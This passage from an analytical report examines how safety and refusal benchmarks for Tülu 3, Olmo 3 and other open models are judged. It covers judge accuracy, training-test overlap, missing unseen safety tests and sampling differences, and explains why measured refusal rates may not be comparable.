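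SORRY-Bench has been run on models from the oldest and newest recipes, but their answers were judged differently. Latif and colleagues measured 3.9% unsafe answers for the final 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model and 7.6% for its Think counterpart, counting answers that gave substantive harmful help. Xie and colleagues measured 12.27% for Llama 2-Chat 70B, but they counted any substantial answer, even to a request for legal advice. Olmo 3 may therefore be no stricter than Llama 2-Chat.

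### Judges, overlapping data and missing tests

A model's measured refusal rate can depend heavily on how its answers are classified. Röttger and colleagues classified the XSTest answers by hand, with GPT-4, and with a simple search for refusal phrases. By hand, they found that Llama 2-Chat without a system prompt fully refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts. GPT-4's classifications gave 72.5%, and the phrase search gave 95.5%. Both automatic methods ranked the models in the same order as the hand classification, so rankings are more trustworthy than exact rates.

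All six of Tülu 3's safety tests used WildGuard to judge the answers. Xie and colleagues measured how well WildGuard and their own fine-tuned judge agreed with human labels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement. WildGuard scored 60.6 and their judge scored 81.0. The comparison favours their judge because they had trained it on other answers to the same prompts.

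WildGuard's errors were mostly refusals that it classified as compliance. It correctly classified 97.7% of the answers that humans had labelled as compliance but only 73.8% of those labelled as refusals. If it made the same errors in Lambert and colleagues' tests, it would have undercounted every model's refusals of harmful prompts and overcounted the harmless prompts each model answered.

Part of the disagreement may come from how refusal is defined. Xie and colleagues counted nonsense and irrelevant replies as refusals, which can make an incapable model look safe. When they translated their requests into Malayalam, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 complied 58 percentage points less often than in English, apparently because it could barely use the language.

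Han, Rao and colleagues trained the WildGuard classifier on WildGuardMix, which also supplied part of Tülu 3's SFT data. WildGuard may therefore judge answers to this kind of prompt unusually well, but that wouldn't necessarily raise Tülu 3's scores. However, the two models may share blind spots, since the same researchers' idea of harm shaped the training data for both. Human labels on a sample of Tülu 3's answers would show how serious this problem is.

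Some test prompts also appeared in the public training data. Before cleaning, WildGuardMix overlapped with 39.7% of the Do Anything Now test and 19.0% of JailbreakTrigger, while WildJailbreak overlapped with 6.3% of HarmBench. Lambert and colleagues removed training examples that shared a long enough run of words with a test prompt, but this method can miss paraphrases.

Competitors may have had the same advantage if they didn't remove training data that overlaps with the tests. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations that Tülu 3 left out, overlaps with 90.3% of the Do Anything Now test. Training on such data could produce a score as high as Qwen's 93.3, but outsiders can't check because Alibaba hasn't released Qwen's training data.

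A more serious problem is that Lambert and colleagues had no unseen safety test, so they could have fitted their choices to the six safety tests without noticing. They did have unseen tests for knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction-following, and didn't look at those scores while developing the models. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on the development test for instruction-following and 24.3 on the unseen one. The unseen test may be harder, but a gap that large shows that a development score can be a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar prompts.

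Ettinger and colleagues partly filled this gap for Olmo 3 by adding StrongReject and three other safety benchmarks. One of these, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and they score it by the share of wrong answers. A model can do well on it just by knowing less, so once again, a broader average that includes WMDP measures more than safety.

The averages for the two families aren't strictly comparable either. Lambert and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token (temperature 0). Olmo 3's Think models quickly broke down at such low temperatures, so Ettinger and colleagues evaluated both the Think and Instruct models with more random sampling.
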